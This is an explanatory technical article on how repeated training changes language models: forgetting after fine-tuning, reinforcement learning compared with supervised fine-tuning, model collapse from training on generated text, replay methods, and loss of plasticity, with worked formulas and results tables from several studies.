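After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, the Llama models' performance in other languages fell by as much as 29.4%, while their knowledge and skills fell by only 4.3%. Multi-turn conversation scores fell by 16.6% for Llama and 10.2% for Gemma. The Gemma models became 54.9% less likely to attempt a task when the request left out necessary information. Their answers were 39.3% less wordy and covered less of the relevant material. Qwen models changed much less on most measures, except performance in other languages.

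Some of these changes may be welcome. A lawyer may prefer shorter answers, and a model that declines an incomplete request could be right to do so. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that the effect depends on the application. But a developer who checks only factual accuracy would miss all of these changes, and so could not decide which to accept.

Common remedies had limited success. Replacing the legal examples with general ones reduced some losses and increased others. Low-rank adaptation, which confines the update to small added matrices, reduced forgetting only to the extent that it also reduced what the model learned about law. Averaging the old and new weights had the same trade-off. Low-rank adaptation did worse in Marek and colleagues' experiment with mathematical text, where the model learned less and forgot more than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

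The studies also disagree about whether larger models forget less. They did in Marek and colleagues' experiments and in most of Harmon and colleagues' comparisons, but Thede and colleagues found no consistent relation between size and forgetting. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. A larger model can store more facts, but this extra capacity doesn't obviously protect habits such as answering at length, which training can change with a small shift in probabilities.

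### Losses over several rounds

Developers often fine-tune a model repeatedly, and the curvature formula helps to show how the damage from separate rounds combines. If two updates A and B start from a low point of the old loss, their joint damage is about

½ AᵀHA + ½ BᵀHB + AᵀHB

The first two terms are the damage that each update would do alone. The last term depends on whether the updates push the old outputs in the same direction. If they do, n equal updates do n² times the damage of one. In the two-weight model, lowering the first weight from 1 to 0.5 raises the old loss to 0.25, and lowering it by another 0.5 raises the loss to 1. If the updates push in unrelated directions, the last term tends to average out, and damage grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates. If B pushes the outputs back, it repairs some of the damage from A. These results hold only for small changes.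 Accuracy must eventually level off because it cannot fall below zero.

Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million weights on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. The model kept all four skills when training included replay, but without it, accuracy on each task collapsed after a single round of training on the next.

Larger models decline more slowly. Harmon and colleagues compare each model only with its immediate predecessor, but their scores can be combined to follow the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 through two stages. The table gives accuracy, corrected for guessing, on 19 liberal arts subjects such as history, law and psychology.

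| Training stages | Original | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, then a few reasoning examples | 74.2 | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| Pretraining on code, then instruction tuning | 74.2 | 67.6 | 63.3 |
| Pretraining on mathematics, then reinforcement learning | 74.2 | 49.5 | 24.5 |

Losses in these subjects accumulated on all three paths. On the mathematical path, the model lost about 25 points at each of the two stages. That was a third of its remaining score at the first stage and half at the second, but two stages are too few to establish a trend. Part of the decline may also reflect how the final model answered. It sometimes produced random text in several languages, and even its mathematics score ended slightly below where it had started.

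A later round of training can also undo earlier damage. Besides supervised fine-tuning, Thede and colleagues tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which gives the model pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The Llama models lost 13.5% of their score for following instructions after supervised fine-tuning, but a subsequent round of DPO reduced the loss to 1.7%. The range of relevant material in their answers rose from 14.1% below the original level to 4.8% above it, although their performance in conversations with several turns recovered only partly.

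Whether damage grows therefore depends on what each round trains the model to do. None of these experiments covers the dozens of rounds a product might go through over several years, and a developer can't safely extrapolate from the first two rounds.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Two groups of researchers have found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, with the same prompts for both methods. In reinforcement learning, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The team trained dozens of versions with different settings so that they could compare those that had learned the new task equally well.

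Scores on six older tests stayed almost level as models learned a new skill through reinforcement learning, but dropped when they learned it through supervised fine-tuning. The drop was sharpest when the new skill was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss on the older tests. A robot control model that learned to pick up a can showed a similar difference in its ability to open and close drawers.

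*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Lowering the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning made the models forget less, but they then never reached the same score on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data.

Both groups attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers come from an outside source and may be ones the model would rarely give. Reinforcement learning uses answers the model has just produced, called on-policy data.

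To measure how far training moves a model's answers, Shenfeld and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities p and q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model must name any even digit when it sees a picture of an even number. For a picture of a 4, it gives "four" a probability of 60%, "zero" 10% and odd digits 30%. Reinforcement learning can reach perfect accuracy by scaling up the even answers in proportion, to about 86% and 14%. The divergence of the new probabilities from the old is then log(1/0.7), or about 0.36. If a supervised training set labels every even picture "zero", the model has to move all its probability to "zero", and the divergence is log(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Both retrained models are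 always right, but the supervised one has changed much more.

An experiment of this kind used a small network that had first learned to recognise digits and clothing. The network was then trained further on odd and even digits alone and tested on clothing. A curve based on the divergence of the old model from the new one, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Curves based on the size of the weight change accounted for 34% to 58%, which fits the two-weight example, where the larger change was harmless and the smaller one was not.

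Researchers calculated which correct labels would change the network least and used those for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is the best evidence that the choice of training answers matters more than the training method. Reinforcement learning's advantage does not come from penalising wrong answers, since a version that learned only from its own correct answers did about as well.

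The relation is weaker in language models, where Shenfeld and colleagues report that divergence accounted for 71% of the variation. They attribute the rest to imprecise measurement. They did not test the largest models and leave open whether the relation holds for them. Divergence on the new task is thus a useful warning sign that a developer can measure without old data, but it can't replace tests of the old skills.

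Part of the theory is also incomplete. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that reinforcement learning reaches the successful answers closest to the original model. The proof uses the divergence of the new model from the old, but the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence of the old model from the new. These are different quantities, although both predicted forgetting well in the digit experiment. The proof also does not explain why changing a model's answers to the new task should harm its performance on other tasks, and the researchers say that this mechanism remains unknown.

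Chen and colleagues used a simulation to explore when reinforcement learning should forget less than supervised fine-tuning. They represented a model's answers as a curve with one or two peaks and trained it to cover a new peak while keeping an old one. When the curve had one peak, the equivalent of supervised fine-tuning lost 64% of the old peak and the equivalent of reinforcement learning lost 70%. When the curve had a second peak that was free to move, supervised fine-tuning lost 12% of the old peak, while reinforcement learning moved the second peak and left the old one almost intact. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models resemble the two-peak case because they already give many different kinds of answer.

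Other results complicate this account. DPO normally uses a fixed set of responses, so it isn't on-policy, yet in a matched comparison by Thede and colleagues it lowered average scores by 2.7%, against 12.7% for supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SimPO, a related method, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The two methods may differ because DPO's loss compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting version, which discourages large changes, while SimPO's loss does not.

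Among released models, Harmon and colleagues saw no clear difference between reinforcement learning and supervised training. QwQ, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained with reinforcement learning, lost 5.4% of the questions, and a supervised model from DeepSeek with the same starting point lost 6.0%. This comparison is much less controlled than the laboratory experiments because companies use different data and often combine methods, but it suggests that the choice of data can matter as much as the choice of method.

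Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already sometimes produces, so it is a poor way to teach a fact or language that was absent from the model's earlier training. Chen and colleagues found a compromise that uses supervised fine-tuning and takes less compute. The current model generates new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, and the developer keeps the correct ones. This greatly reduced forgetting, but generating the answers just once, before training began, did not.

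### Whether a lost capability is erased or suppressed

A model that no longer gives a right answer may have lost the information, or it may still contain it but fail to use it. Training erased information from the two-weight model when it changed the first weight from 1 to 0, because the new weights contain no record of the old value. A large network can store information in more places, so its early layers might still represent a fact after its later layers have learned to respond without it. Researchers sometimes call this second kind of decline spurious forgetting.

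The clearest evidence for suppression comes from changing the prompt without changing the weights. Harmon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder with ordinary chat prompts and found what looked like heavy forgetting. When asked about an American president, for example, the model might reply with code that contained the answer. Much of the apparent loss disappeared when the researchers put a few worked examples before each question. The knowledge must have been in the fine-tuned weights, since a few examples of the format could not have supplied it.

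When the options were numbers, other models that had trained on code answered with the number instead of the letter. Marking such an answer wrong counts a change of format as a loss of knowledge. This matters for the table of released models above, where some of the largest losses are in models with narrow training. Harmon and colleagues also cite Kotha and colleagues, who concluded that fine-tuning mainly distorts how a model infers which task it faces.

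Evidence from repair methods is harder to interpret, because a method that brings in the old weights or new training data may be putting the capability back. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) repair a model by first subtracting its original weights from the fine-tuned ones. They then use singular value decomposition to write each matrix of differences as a sum of simple patterns of different strengths. They assume that a few strong patterns carry the new skill and that the many weak ones are mostly noise from the random batches used in training. They discard every pattern below a threshold, which for a square matrix is about 2.9 times the median strength, and add the rest to the original weights. The calculation requires no data and takes minutes.

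One study fine-tuned two models with 3 or 4 billion weights on seven tasks each and tested them on nine unrelated benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. The study's repair method recovered on average 80.9% of the losses, and it kept 73.1% of the incidental gains and 97.3% of the accuracy on the fine-tuning task. Simply averaging the old and new weights recovered 76.3% of the losses but kept only 55.8% of the gains.

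These results show that much of the damage was separable from the new skill. They do not show that the fine-tuned weights still contained the lost capability, because the repaired model starts from the original weights, which already had it. Simply restoring the original weights would also recover everything that was lost, but it would remove the new skill.

*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attaches a small extra network. This network reads the model's internal calculations and adds a correction just before the model chooses each token. A gate turns the correction on for general prompts and off for prompts from the specialist field. To avoid training a new extra network for every model, the researchers trained a generator that produces the network's weights. The generator's input is a record of how the fine-tuned model's internal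 activity on 150 general prompts differs from the original model's.

Tests of the method used Qwen and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion weights, fine-tuned by low-rank adaptation. In specialist fields absent from the generator's training data, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average general score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' specialist score. The first figure compares the repaired models with the originals, so it does not show how much of the loss the repair recovered.

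The extra network has about 10 million weights. Marek and colleagues give a typical capacity of 2 to 4 bits per weight, so it could hold at most about 5 megabytes, far too little for a large model's general knowledge. It must draw mainly on what the fine-tuned model still calculates, which supports the suppression explanation. But the researchers trained their repairs on general questions with correct answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning to answer that sort of question.

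The methods differ in what they need, and therefore in what their success can prove.

| Recovery | Original weights needed? | Data needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt (Harmon and colleagues) | No | A few examples | Much of the apparent loss disappeared |
| DPO after supervised fine-tuning (Thede and colleagues) | No | A large set of response pairs | Partial recovery, nearly complete for some skills |
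| Removing weak patterns (Abro and Tahir) | Yes | None | 80.9% of losses recovered |
| Extra network (Tang and colleagues) | Yes, to compare internal activity | Labelled general examples to train the generator | 93.4% of the original general score |
| Averaging old and new weights (Harmon and colleagues) | Yes | None | Small gains for one model, harm to two others |

DPO restored Llama's ability to follow instructions without using the original weights. This doesn't show whether the ability had survived fine-tuning, because the DPO training data could have taught it again. A fairer test would compare how much training the fine-tuned model needs with how much a similar model that never had the skill would need. If the fine-tuned model learns much faster, some of the skill probably survived.

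Averaging old and new weights is the clearest failure in the table. Schumann and colleagues had used it successfully on a small text classifier, but when Harmon and colleagues averaged OpenThinker3 with its starting model, the result often repeated words and phrases without reaching an answer. They suspect that the two sets of weights were too far apart. The failure doesn't prove that anything had been erased, since the starting model still had every old skill. But keeping the old weights doesn't guarantee a successful repair, and a developer may have to choose between the old version and the new one.

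The evidence for real erasure comes mainly from the capacity experiments. A model that is already full must lose some stored information to learn anything new, and no prompt can recover information that the weights no longer hold. The heavily trained models of Marek and colleagues behaved as expected of full models. Their four-task experiment is less conclusive, because a model that fails at addition after learning to reverse digits might still contain part of the method for adding. Large models probably undergo both erasure and loss of access to information they still hold, with lost formats and habits easier to recover than overwritten facts.

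## Retraining on the model's own output

Text that a model generates can end up in the training data of its successors. Developers sometimes add it deliberately because it is cheap to produce, and sometimes collect it from the web without knowing where it came from. Training on this text can degrade the next model or help preserve the old model's abilities.

Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the harm that retraining on a model's own output can cause. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the idea widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They studied chains of models in which each generation trains on the output of the one before. The models first lose rare cases, which is called early collapse. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. Some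 researchers also use the term for a different failure, the breakdown of a model after many weight edits.

### How rare cases disappear

*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the process with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times and then makes a new die whose probabilities match the ten results. There is a 16% chance that no 2 comes up. If so, the new die can never show a 2, and neither can any later die made from its rolls. A number that comes up too rarely, but at least once, may recover by luck in the next generation.

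Rare cases are the most likely to vanish. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, consider a word that occurs c times in the original data. If each generation trains on a sample of the same size from the one before, the word's chance of surviving k generations is at least

1 − e^(−c/k)

A word that occurs 100 times has an over 99.99% chance of surviving ten generations of retraining. For a word that occurs once, the chance is about 10%, or about 16% by a more exact formula.

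Something similar happens to quantities such as people's heights. Suppose a model represents heights by a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Each generation draws 100 heights from the current curve and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those 100 heights most probable. The new variance is

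v_new = (1/100) · Σ (x − m)²

where m is the average of the 100 heights. Because m comes from the sample itself, the heights lie slightly closer to m than to the true mean, and the new variance is on average only 99% of the old one. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. A curve with that variance has very few unusual people. About 4.6% of the original population was more than two standard deviations from the mean, but only about 0.1% of the new one is that far away.

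Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. The expected value is an average over all possible chains of models, and a few chains with a very large variance keep that average constant. A typical chain loses variance because random rises and falls multiply. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the starting value. After 100 generations, a typical chain has about 36% of its original variance with the correction and about 13% without it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) warns that an average over many chains can therefore hide a loss of diversity that is very likely in any single chain.

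The loss is slow when samples are large. Suresh and colleagues show that the spread of a Gaussian takes roughly as many generations to vanish as there are samples in each generation. With a million heights instead of 100, the expected variance would still be 99.99% of the original after 100 generations. Language models train on billions or trillions of tokens, so chance omissions alone would take a very long time to ruin them, but could remove the rarest material early. Shumailov and colleagues name two further sources of error, which larger samples do not remove: a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best weights.

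### Nine generations of a small language model

To test the effect on text, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They first fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would have to choose from. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

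When later generations trained only on generated text, they became worse at predicting real articles. The paper describes the change as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which presumably means that perplexity rose by that much, since the first model was already at 34. A rise of 28 would bring it to 62, still well below the 115 of the model before fine-tuning. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a milder result in the 2023 preprint, where perplexity rose, then fell, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

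The samples look worse than one would expect from these numbers. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled text about churches, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Most of the later text was more predictable to the original model, but some was text it would almost never have produced.

In a second version, the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data at every generation, and performance fell only slightly. They also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the original data.

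Generating the text with beam search probably made the damage worse. Beam search, which here kept the five most probable continuations at each step, favours common wording, so rare wording would disappear faster than under random sampling.

### Replacing data or accumulating them

Developers normally keep their old data when they train a new model. Meta's training datasets, for example, grew from 1.4 to 2 to 15 trillion tokens over the first three generations of Llama. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore tested both replacing the old data and adding to it. They first trained small language models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size. The next model started from random weights and trained either on the new dataset alone or on all the datasets so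 far.

The table gives the models' loss on stories that were not in their training data. Temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At 1.0, the software samples tokens according to the model's probabilities, and at 0.3 it strongly favours the most probable tokens.

| Model and temperature | First model | Fourth, data accumulated | Fourth, data replaced | Tenth, data replaced |
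|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights, 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9 million weights, 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights, 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not tested |

A loss of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6, and a loss of 9.85 to a perplexity of about 19,000. So the temperature mattered far more than the number of generations, but it made almost no difference when the old data stayed in the training set.

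Accumulation also gave the later models more data and more training steps, which may be why their loss fell. To test whether size alone explained the benefit, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained each model on a dataset as large as the accumulated one but generated entirely by the previous model. GPT-2's loss at the fourth generation was 2.18, lower than 2.39 but still higher than the first model's. Keeping the original stories therefore helped in a way that extra generated text did not, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories.

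A simple model explains the difference. Let c be the error of the first model when it fits a straight-line relation to noisy data. After n generations the errors are

replaced: c · n

accumulated: c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

With replacement, each generation adds the same squared error, c, to what it inherits. With accumulation, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise adds only c/n². After ten generations, the squared error is 10c with replacement but 1.55c with accumulation, and with accumulation it never exceeds about 1.64c. If the data are all generated but the dataset grows each time, the nth generation adds c/n. The squared error is then 2.93c after ten generations and keeps rising slowly without limit.

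These results concern average error, which can stay low while rare cases disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. When data accumulated, the generated faces still varied in major respects but rarely included glasses or accessories. The models could still reproduce the glasses in a given photograph, so they had kept the ability to represent glasses but used it less often.

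Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment they discuss, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because they counted only error that grows without limit.

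Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic decline in models that train on growing collections of real and generated text. They expect these models to lose some rare material but can't say how much. Schaeffer also worked on the 2024 experiments, so the forecast does not independently confirm them.

### Which mixtures stay stable

Accumulation protects a model most clearly if it trains on everything collected so far. In practice, a developer may only have enough computing power to train on a fixed amount of data. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) let real and generated data accumulate but trained each generation on a subset of constant size. Performance declined slowly. If every generation adds as much text as the original dataset contained, the original makes up only a tenth of the collection by the tenth generation, and about the same share of a random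 subset.

A developer can also keep a fixed set of real data and add a limited amount of generated text. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Bertrand and colleagues that this is stable if the generated share is small. But *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that a generated share of only 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Both results can be true, since a model can remain stable and still gain nothing from more data.

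Filtering the generated text may do better than limiting its share. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), a verifier discards generated examples it judges to be bad. An analysis of a simple linear model shows that the next model can then be better than the last, depending on how many examples the old model generates, how strict the verifier is, and whether its judgements are biased. A verifier that rejects text for being unusual would worsen the loss of rare cases.

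Another kind of filter is meant to remove all generated text. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) study a mathematical model in which an adversary inserts a generator's past output into the examples it learns from. They find conditions under which data cleaning, output filtering and watermarking (marking generated text with a hidden pattern) work, and others under which they can fail. An archive of text from before chatbots became common avoids the problem, but it doesn't cover later events. Shumailov and colleagues therefore argue that developers also need a continuing supply of new human text.

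### Replay from a frozen copy

A model's own output can also protect it during fine-tuning when used for replay. Companies seldom publish their pretraining data, so people who fine-tune a downloaded model usually have no old examples to mix in with the new ones. Marek and colleagues had the model generate replay data instead.

Before fine-tuning, they save a frozen copy of the model. They give it only a marker that opens a document, and it writes text by picking tokens at random according to its own probabilities. Fine-tuning then minimises

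L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay

Here L_new is the loss on the new task, L_replay is a penalty calculated on the replay text, and λ is the penalty's weight. L_replay can be either the ordinary training loss, which treats each token in the replay text as the right answer, or the KL divergence of the frozen copy's probabilities from those of the model in training.

The KL penalty preserves more information because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, including those the copy did not sample. In the die example, if ten rolls did not include a 2, ordinary training would set the new die's probability of rolling a 2 to zero, while the KL penalty would still train it toward one in six.

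Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning improved its mathematics but made it forget some of its earlier training. The KL penalty reduced forgetting the most, whether the replay text came from the real pretraining data or from the model itself. Training on replay text with the ordinary loss did only slightly worse.

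They also fine-tuned a released chat model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Developers had trained the model to answer users, but when given only the opening marker, it produced text like its pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial, an article on Cinderella and some Python code. Llama's pretraining data are not public, so the researchers compared this text with the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3.

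With the KL penalty, both kinds of replay almost eliminated the drop in performance on three tests of science and general knowledge. But when the researchers used the ordinary loss on the OLMo text, Llama forgot more than it did with no replay at all. They suggest that the ordinary loss forced Llama to learn an unfamiliar kind of text, whereas the KL penalty only limited changes to its predictions.

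Replay also allowed faster fine-tuning, at a high learning rate, without much forgetting. It reduced forgetting more than using a larger model did. But replay could not give a model spare capacity, and under a strong penalty, some small or heavily trained models never reached the target loss on the new text, even after 100 passes through the data.

The three tests of the Llama model measured knowledge, so they don't show whether replay preserves a chatbot's habits, such as asking for missing information or handling a long conversation. Most of the other experiments used models with at most 46 million weights and only one new task.

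### Why generated text can harm one model and protect another

In the TinyStories experiments, every new model started from random weights. When the generated stories replaced the originals, the new model had nothing else to learn from, so it could not learn a word that they left out. In the replay experiments, the model started from the old weights, which already contained the rare cases. It learned the new skill from the new data, and the generated text only discouraged changes to what it already knew. If the replay text leaves out a rare subject, the model's knowledge of that subject is less protected, but the omission does not itself delete it.

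The number of generations also matters. In the heights example, one round of sampling reduces the expected variance by 1%, which a developer might never notice, but ten rounds reduce it by about 10%. Marek and colleagues generated replay text only once for the mathematics and Verilog experiments.

In their experiment with four successive tasks, they instead generated new replay examples from the current model before each task. When the model learned the fourth task, its addition problems came from a copy that had already trained on generated addition problems in two earlier rounds. The model still added correctly, but addition follows a single rule, which a model can recover from almost any varied set of correct examples. Repeated sampling could gradually remove knowledge that doesn't follow such a rule, such as knowledge of a rare dialect.

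A developer who generates new replay text from the latest version of the model at every update, and discards the earlier text, replaces the record of the old material each time. The accumulation results suggest keeping the first batch of replay text, or the original frozen model, and adding to it. Marek and colleagues did not test either approach over a long series of updates.

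## Loss of the ability to learn

Repeated training can make a network slower to learn new material, even if it forgets nothing. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, where plasticity is a network's ability to learn new material with a given amount of training. A developer would notice it when an update needs more training than the last one did, or no longer brings the model up to the required standard.

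### Plasticity loss without forgetting

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) separated this problem from forgetting. The researchers trained an image classifier on five classes of pictures, then on ten, and so on up to 100. At every stage it trained on pictures from all the classes so far, so that it would not forget the early ones. Its accuracy on a class did not depend on when that class was added. For comparison, the researchers trained a new network from random weights at each stage. The continually trained network did better at first but fell behind after 40 classes. With all 100, its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's.

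The two-weight model from the discussion of forgetting forgot without losing its ability to learn. Training on a new input destroyed its old answer, but it could relearn that answer as quickly as before. In such a simple network, the speed of learning depends on the inputs and the learning rate, not on the current weights. In a network with many layers, the gradient for one layer also depends on the weights in the others, so earlier training can slow later training.

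### Two ways to measure it

Researchers can measure plasticity by giving a network a long series of equally difficult tasks and recording how well it learns each one. Dohare and colleagues made such a series by pairing up the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One task might be to tell stop signs from school buses. For each pair, they trained the network on 1,200 pictures and tested it on 200 others.

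Accuracy reached 88% on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task it had fallen close to that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some learning rates it fell even lower. The preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reports 89% for an early task and 77% for the 2,000th. The networks were small, and the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models impossible at the time because a single training run cost millions of dollars.

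Tasks made from ordinary text are rarely equally difficult, so researchers usually measure a language model's ability to learn with a probe. At intervals they copy the model, train the copy on a task that the main training never includes, record how quickly its loss falls, and discard the copy. The score is the area under the loss curve, and a larger area means slower learning. Suppose the loss at four evenly spaced checks is 5, 3, 2 and 2 for an early copy and 5, 4, 3 and 2 for a later one. Both copies end at the same loss, but the average loss is 3 for the first and 3.5 for the second.

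### Long-pretrained models that fine-tune worse

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took published versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion weights, from many points in its pretraining and gave them all the same instruction tuning. The later versions were better before tuning. After tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion on a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. It did about as well as a version with half as much pretraining. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

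They attribute it to growing sensitivity. When they added random noise to the weights of small models, noise of the same size did more damage after longer pretraining. Their analysis of a two-layer linear network suggests why. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also increases the damage from noise by about

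2dγ² · σ

where d is the width of the network and γ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose that 2dγ² is 0.5. A pattern of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1 to the damage, so it is worth learning. A pattern of strength 0.2 lowers the loss by only 0.04 and adds 0.1. Past a certain point, further pretraining therefore makes the network worse once somebody disturbs its weights.

This explanation concerns forgetting, the damage to old knowledge. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) go further and argue that overtrained models are more plastic than others, so they learn new material more readily and lose old material in the process. They attribute this to sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. Near a minimum with curvature h, a gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh, where η is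 the learning rate. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots and ends further away, so a high learning rate keeps training out of sharp regions. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the weights settle where the curvature is higher and a given change to them does more harm.

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that large language models follow this pattern. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) offers some support. In models with 60 million weights, a training method that avoids sharp regions delayed overtraining. Lowering the learning rate over a shorter final period also reduced forgetting. So did higher peak learning rates, as in Marek and colleagues' experiments.

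Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models with 30 million weights on six tasks, choosing the best learning rate for each. Very long pretraining eventually made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting the original kind of text for four of the tasks, and worse at the new task itself for two. Only the second result is a loss of plasticity, so overtraining seems to mainly cause extra forgetting, and sometimes a loss of plasticity as well.

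### Eight languages in a cycle

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (June 2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge of the AI company Zyphra measured plasticity in language models directly. They trained eight models with 5 to 314 million weights, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then repeated the cycle, starting with new samples of English. Each cycle took 40 billion tokens, and the experiment ran for up to 48 cycles.

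After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which they chose because it has little in common with the other eight languages. At first, more training on those eight languages generally helped the models learn Vietnamese. The area under the Vietnamese loss curve fell by 0.5% for the model with 53 million weights and by more than 1.5% for the largest. But the area eventually began to rise in every model, immediately after the first cycle in the two smallest and after the seventh in the model with 83 million weights.

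The rise was small, and the effect of the last language before the probe could easily hide it. For the smallest model, the area was 1.7% larger after Russian than after English. To find the onset more exactly, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues added probes after Chinese and German, which help with Vietnamese about as much as Russian does, and averaged over three probes at a time. A model can still learn after the onset. The ability of the model with 27 million weights to learn began to decline after 80 billion tokens, but until 320 billion it still learned Vietnamese at least as fast as it had after the first cycle.

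The researchers then trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. These models also became slower to learn Vietnamese, although the one with 27 million weights became slower than it was at the start only after 475 billion tokens. The decline can therefore happen without sudden changes of language, though such changes probably make it happen sooner.

Some other explanations are unlikely. Training software uses running averages of past gradients to help set the size of each step, and outdated averages could slow learning, but the researchers cleared them before each new language. They also kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, which rules out the declining rate that Rofin and colleagues blame for overtraining. Runs of more than 20 cycles had to repeat text because each language's training set held 100 billion tokens, but every loss of learning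 ability began within the first 15 cycles.

### The fitted law and its limits

From the eight onsets, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues derived the law

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

where T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins and P is the number of weights. The table compares the law with the onsets they observed.

| Weights (millions) | Observed onset (tasks) | Observed onset (billion tokens) | Onset by the law (tasks) |
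|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 30 | 9 |
| 27 | 16 | 80 | 19 |
| 39 | 18 | 90 | 25 |
| 53 | 54 | 270 | 32 |
| 83 | 54 | 270 | 46 |
| 106 | 62 | 310 | 56 |
| 314 | 118 | 590 | 138 |

For a model with 1 billion weights, P^0.8269 is about 2.77 × 10⁷, and T is about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. A model ten times larger can train on about 6.7 times as many tokens (10^0.8269) before it declines, which is a third fewer tokens per weight. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that increasing size alone delays the loss, but with diminishing returns.

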